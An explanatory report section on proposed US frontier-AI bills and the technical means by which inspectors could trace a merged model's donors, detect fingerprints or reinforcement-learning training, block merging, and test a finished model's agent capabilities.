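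The US Congress is considering three bills on the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before developers release an advanced model. If its definition of an advanced model included merges, a merged model would need approval even without a new training run. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see both specialist models being trained and a later merge.

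The duties in the third bill, the FRONTIER Act, depend partly on who the developer is. As introduced in July 2026, the bill set requirements such as model cards, independent audits and incident reports according to the developer's size, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors have since revised it. ArcaMax reported that the Great American AI Act, a draft from which the bill developed, covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under a limit like that, a large company would have the same duties whether it trained a model or merged it, while a hobbyist or small firm merging public models would have none.

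## What do a merged model's weights and behaviour reveal?

An inspector with a merged model's weights, its base model and the right list of candidate donors can usually work out which donors were merged and in what proportions. It is hard to tell from the weights how a donor learned its skill or whether the merged model still has it. Finding out what the model can do requires testing it, and a low score may only mean that the test failed to elicit the skill.

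### Recognising a donor by subtraction

After a simple weighted merge, the difference between the merged model's weights and the base model's is the sum of the donors' task vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Comparing this difference with each candidate's task vector shows which ones the sum includes.

Suppose there are two donors, whose task vectors u and v both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.08, about the same as between McClendon's two agents. The developer used coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, which the inspector doesn't know. The inspector multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, which gives the inner products:

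r · u = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.632

r · v = 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 = 0.448

Both are slightly higher than the true coefficients because u and v overlap. To correct for this, the inspector solves two equations for the unknown coefficients a and b:

a + 0.08b = 0.632

0.08a + b = 0.448

The solution is a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. If the inspector adds an unrelated model to the candidates, that model's coefficient is close to zero.

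The more alike the donors are, the harder it is to tell their contributions apart. An error of 0.01 in one inner product shifts that donor's coefficient by about 0.01 when the cosine between the donors is 0.08, but by almost 0.4 when it is 0.987.

In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) turned this idea into a public tool. It reads about half a million weights from each type of weight matrix, at the same positions in every model, so it downloads 100–300 MB instead of 15 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. They tried it on three public models descended from Mistral-7B.

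| Model | How its developer made it | What the tool recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | SLERP of two models, in proportions that vary by layer | the published proportions, with a correlation of 0.999 in attention layers and 0.970 in the others |
| Monarch-7B | DARE and TIES, with coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | derived from Monarch-7B alone | 1.000 for Monarch-7B and about 0 for two decoys |

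The Monarch result is impressive because DARE drops weight changes at random and the task vectors of two of the three donors had a correlation of 0.987. The random errors probably average out because so many weights are sampled.

Even so, the tool did not classify Monarch as a merge. To be classified as one, a model needs a mixture of parents that explains at least 30% of the difference that the best single parent leaves unexplained, and Monarch reached only 22%. An exact merge reaches nearly 100%, and a merge with some later fine-tuning reaches about 40%. But a model that isn't a merge can reach about 25%, because adding a second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. The margin between a fine-tuned merge and an ordinary fine-tuned model is narrow, and Bin Adil and Aamir chose to miss some merges rather than wrongly accuse developers.

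The result also depends on which candidate models are listed. When the team replaced Monarch with older ancestors in the list for AlphaMonarch, the tool gave one ancestor a coefficient of 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry and isn't part of any merge recipe. An inspector could be misled in the same way if the real donor is private.

The tool can also scan a model without a list, but it suggests a merge only when the parents come from different model families. Agents are easy to merge only within a family, so the scan would usually miss merged agents. The inspector would therefore have to compare the model with public fine-tuned versions of its base. At about two minutes each, comparing it with a sample of 1,000 versions one after another would take about 33 hours, which is feasible.

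Nobody seems to have tried this on merged agents. M2A leaves the reasoning model out of more than half the layers, and fitting each layer separately should show where it is missing. ARM would be harder to detect because it copies only a few neurons, which would hardly affect the overall fit. Those neurons still restored part of the merged agent's customer-service skill, so a donor's share of the weights can be a poor measure of its contribution to a skill.

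### Finding a model's relatives

An inspector who doesn't know which donor models were merged can start by looking for related models. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes each layer by how it relates the words in the vocabulary to one another, which allows models to be compared regardless of their size or the order of their neurons. The distance between two models is an angle, from 0 for identical models to about 1.57 radians for unrelated ones.

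| Relationship | Pairs | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its starting model | 59 | 0.141 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 32 | 0.146 |
| Model before and after continued pretraining | 9 | 1.441 |
| Distilled model and its teacher | 4 | 1.568 |
| Unrelated models from different developers | 2,625 | 1.568 |

Merged models are easy to link to their parents, but at these distances between weights they look like ordinary fine-tuned models. The distance also doesn't show which of two models came first. Several large developers now combine their specialists by distillation, which no comparison of weights can reveal, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and inherits none of its weights.

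In another test, Ritch looked for 83 known parent-child pairs among thousands of pairs of unrelated models. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would count as related, the method found 82 of the 83 (99%). PhyloLM, which compares the text that models produce, found 66%. When Ritch added unrelated models from the same developer, the figures fell to 94% and 62%. Models from one developer often behave alike without sharing any weights, so a method that compares outputs can mistake them for related models.

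Such comparisons are also cheap. Ritch estimates that comparing every pair among 1,000 models, each with 8 billion weights, would cost about $30, not counting downloads. In a check of 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, two models seemed unrelated to their listed parents. Some others matched a different model more closely, including eight that listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but were almost identical to its base version.

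Researchers often draw the relationships between models as family trees, but a merged model doesn't fit on a tree because it has at least two parents. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) assumes each model has a single parent, although a preliminary experiment identified both parents of a merged model.

### Testing whether two models are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models are alike by chance, which can't be judged from a distance alone. The null hypothesis is that the models were trained from separate random weights. If so, training would have been just as likely to produce certain altered copies of a model, such as one with its neurons in a different order. The test measures how similar the two real models are, then repeats the measurement with many altered copies of one of them. Under the null hypothesis,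 the probability that the real pair is more similar than all of 99 copies is 1 in 100.

The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. A second version of the test works across different architectures and can show which parts of two models are related, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

For a merged model, this test can identify the base model but not the added agent, which is what an inspector would most want to identify. Every model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B started from the same random weights, so the test should find that they are all related, whether or not one was a donor for another.

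Tests that use only a model's outputs have the same limitation. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model and its suspected parent many varied prompts and checks whether they agree more often than the suspected parent agrees with unrelated control models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests, but they require knowing the order of at least some of the original training data, which few developers publish.

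*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a test on more merges. Its method, LLMPrint, uses 300 pairs of similar words, such as two animals or two colours. For each pair, the researchers search for a prompt that makes the base model slightly more likely to output one word than the other. They then check whether another model is also more likely to output the same words. They set the threshold for a match using 13 unrelated models.

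LLMPrint linked 64 of 70 merged models from Hugging Face to their base, Llama-3-8B. In the main tests with the same base, it wrongly linked none of 373 fine-tuned versions of other models. Preparing the prompts took about 60 processor-hours, but checking a model takes 14 seconds if its word probabilities are available and about half an hour if they aren't. An inspector could use it on a model that a company offers only online, whose weights aren't available to subtract.

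### Fingerprints that survive a merge

The developer of a donor model can make it easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint, usually by training the model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret prompt. If a merged model gives the same answer, it almost certainly contains that donor. *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024), the first study of how merging affects fingerprints and watermarks (statistical patterns in a model's text), found that fingerprints survived better.

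Older fingerprints still fade when the donor makes up a small part of the merge. In the tests in *MergePrint*, they nearly disappeared once the donor's share was 50% or less, even when the merged model kept its skills. The researchers therefore trained their fingerprint on a weakened copy of the donor:

θ_weak = θ₀ + 0.1 (θ_donor − θ₀)

If a copy containing only a tenth of the donor's task vector still gives the secret answer, a real merge with a larger share should too. The fingerprint remained detectable in merges that were only 10% donor, and most fingerprints survived in merges of up to seven models. In merges of three Llama 2 models, two of which had their own fingerprints, the secret answers appeared at least 99% of the time on average. Planting a fingerprint took less than ten minutes.

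Planting many fingerprints is another option. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 of them. More than 60% of the fingerprints survived when the researchers merged this version with the official instruction-tuned model.

An inspector can use a fingerprint without the donor's weights, which would help if the donor were private. But the donor's developer must have planted the fingerprint before release and be willing to share the secret. Most public agents presumably have no fingerprint. A fingerprint that survives when the donor has a 10% share of the merge also doesn't show that the skill survived, since a tenth of an agent's task vector may be too little to make a model use tools.

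### Do the weights show that a skill came from reinforcement learning?

A rule that restricts RL in many-step environments would be easier to enforce if RL left a recognisable mark. The most obvious sign, a change to only a small share of the weights, is unreliable. Researchers have measured some RL agents in which training changed only 3% of the weights and others in which it changed more than half. RL with LoRA usually changes nearly all of them at least slightly.

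After merging, the share of changed weights is a still weaker sign of how a model was trained. Suppose RL changed 30% of an agent's weights and SFT changed 95% of a medical model's. If the two sets of changes are distributed independently, a merge that adds both will differ from the base in about 96.5% of its weights, which looks like the result of SFT alone.

The size of the weight change doesn't reliably show how a model was made either. RL usually changes the weights less than SFT does, but merging with a small coefficient or very light SFT can also produce a small change. In Bin Adil and Aamir's tests, the weights of Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with those of Llama 2, even though the model had been fine-tuned on instructions. The tool misclassified it as a copy of Llama 2 in a different number format.

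The direction of the change may be more informative. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) split each weight matrix into directions and compared these between models. They report that this can distinguish models that share a base but differ in post-training procedure or amount of training data. They also cite findings that RL tends not to change a matrix's strongest directions, while LoRA adds new directions outside them.

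This method might detect RL training in a single fine-tuned model, but merging mixes each donor's weight changes with those of the others, and merging techniques such as TIES also remove some of the changes. Researchers could test whether any mark of RL survives by training the same agent once with SFT and once with RL, merging each version with the same specialist, and checking whether the method can tell the merged models apart, but nobody seems to have done this.

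It would often be easier to identify the donor and look up how its developer trained it. For example, if the remainder contains Search-R1's task vector, the public description of Search-R1 shows that it learned to search by RL. This works only if the donor is known and its description is accurate.

### Releases that stop working when merged

Some researchers have tried to prevent merging instead of detecting it. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) rearrange a finished model's neurons and rescale parts of its attention layers. These changes cancel out when the model runs alone, so its outputs stay the same. But its weights no longer line up with those of other models from the same base, so merging it fails for the same reason as merging separately trained models. *Model Unmerging* (2025) uses more complicated changes to the attention layers.

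Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested four of these protections on Qwen2-7B in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* and could largely undo them all. Merged models scored an average of 49.1 without protection, between 2.3 and 15.8 with it, and between 47.1 and 49.0 after the team removed it.

Protections that change the training may last longer. In *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) start by spreading what the model has learned more evenly across its layers. They report that their protection reduced the accuracy of merged models by up to 90%, while the protected model lost less than 1.5%. Guo and colleagues could only partly undo this protection on an image model. Their own protection withstood their attack better, holding the merged model's accuracy on the protected tasks to 27.4%, compared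 with 67.2% for an unprotected merge.

The method in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* relies on the fact that most merges, including plain averages, rescale each task vector. During fine-tuning, the researchers therefore reward the model for doing well at full strength and for doing badly at any other strength. In simplified form, training minimises

L(θ₀ + τ) − c × L(θ₀ + sτ)

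where L is the loss, s is a random number other than 1, and c sets how much the second part counts.

On eight image tasks, the protected models averaged 88.1% accuracy when used alone, the same as ordinary ones. The researchers then merged one protected model at a time with seven unprotected ones, using several methods. The merged models averaged between 23% and 42%, compared with 48% to 55% when none was protected. The original model scored 42.5% before any fine-tuning, so one protected model could cancel the benefit of all eight. The researchers chose the best merge coefficient for each method, which favours the person merging and so makes the results more convincing. Further training on task data raised the protected merges only to between 45% and 49%.

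This protection also works for models released as LoRA adapters, which contain only the weight changes. The researchers found that neither of the two earlier methods worked for adapters. One left them as easy to merge as before, and the other made them useless even without merging.

The study's only language-model test used Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, and merges also failed there across a wide range of coefficients. Guo and colleagues did not test this method, and none of these studies protected an agent. For now, an inspector should treat such protection as an obstacle to merging, not as proof that nobody has merged the model.

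### Testing what the finished model can do

Inspectors can also ignore the model's history and test it on agent tasks. They don't need the base model, the donor or training records, and the test works equally well whether the developer trained, merged or distilled the model. The test also measures what a rule about agents is meant to control. Examining the weights can't replace this test, because merged models can be closer to their parents in weights than in behaviour, as Ritch notes.

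A test only shows what a model did under particular conditions. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, can make a large difference. In the M2A study, the SLERP merge beat the original coding agent with one scaffold and did worse than it with another. The expected answer format matters too. The larger Llama 3.1 base model scored so low in mathematics that it appeared unable to do arithmetic, but it had probably just answered in the wrong form.

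All-or-nothing scoring can also hide partial skill, and even a model that scores zero may sometimes succeed. A model that fails all 100 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who can run the model on a task 50 times and recognise a success would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one, if the attempts are independent.

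Inspectors can reduce these risks by trying several scaffolds and prompt formats. If they have the weights, they can also give a copy of the model light SFT on the tool-call format before testing it. This takes more work, and a better method might still bring out more skill. For that reason, a high score is much stronger evidence that the model has a skill than a low score is that it lacks one.

Identifying the donor model can help an inspector choose better tests. An inspector who finds Search-R1's task vector in a model knows to test that model with a search tool, using the call format Search-R1 learned. The inspector can also run the same test on the pre-merge target model to see how much of the skill the merge added.
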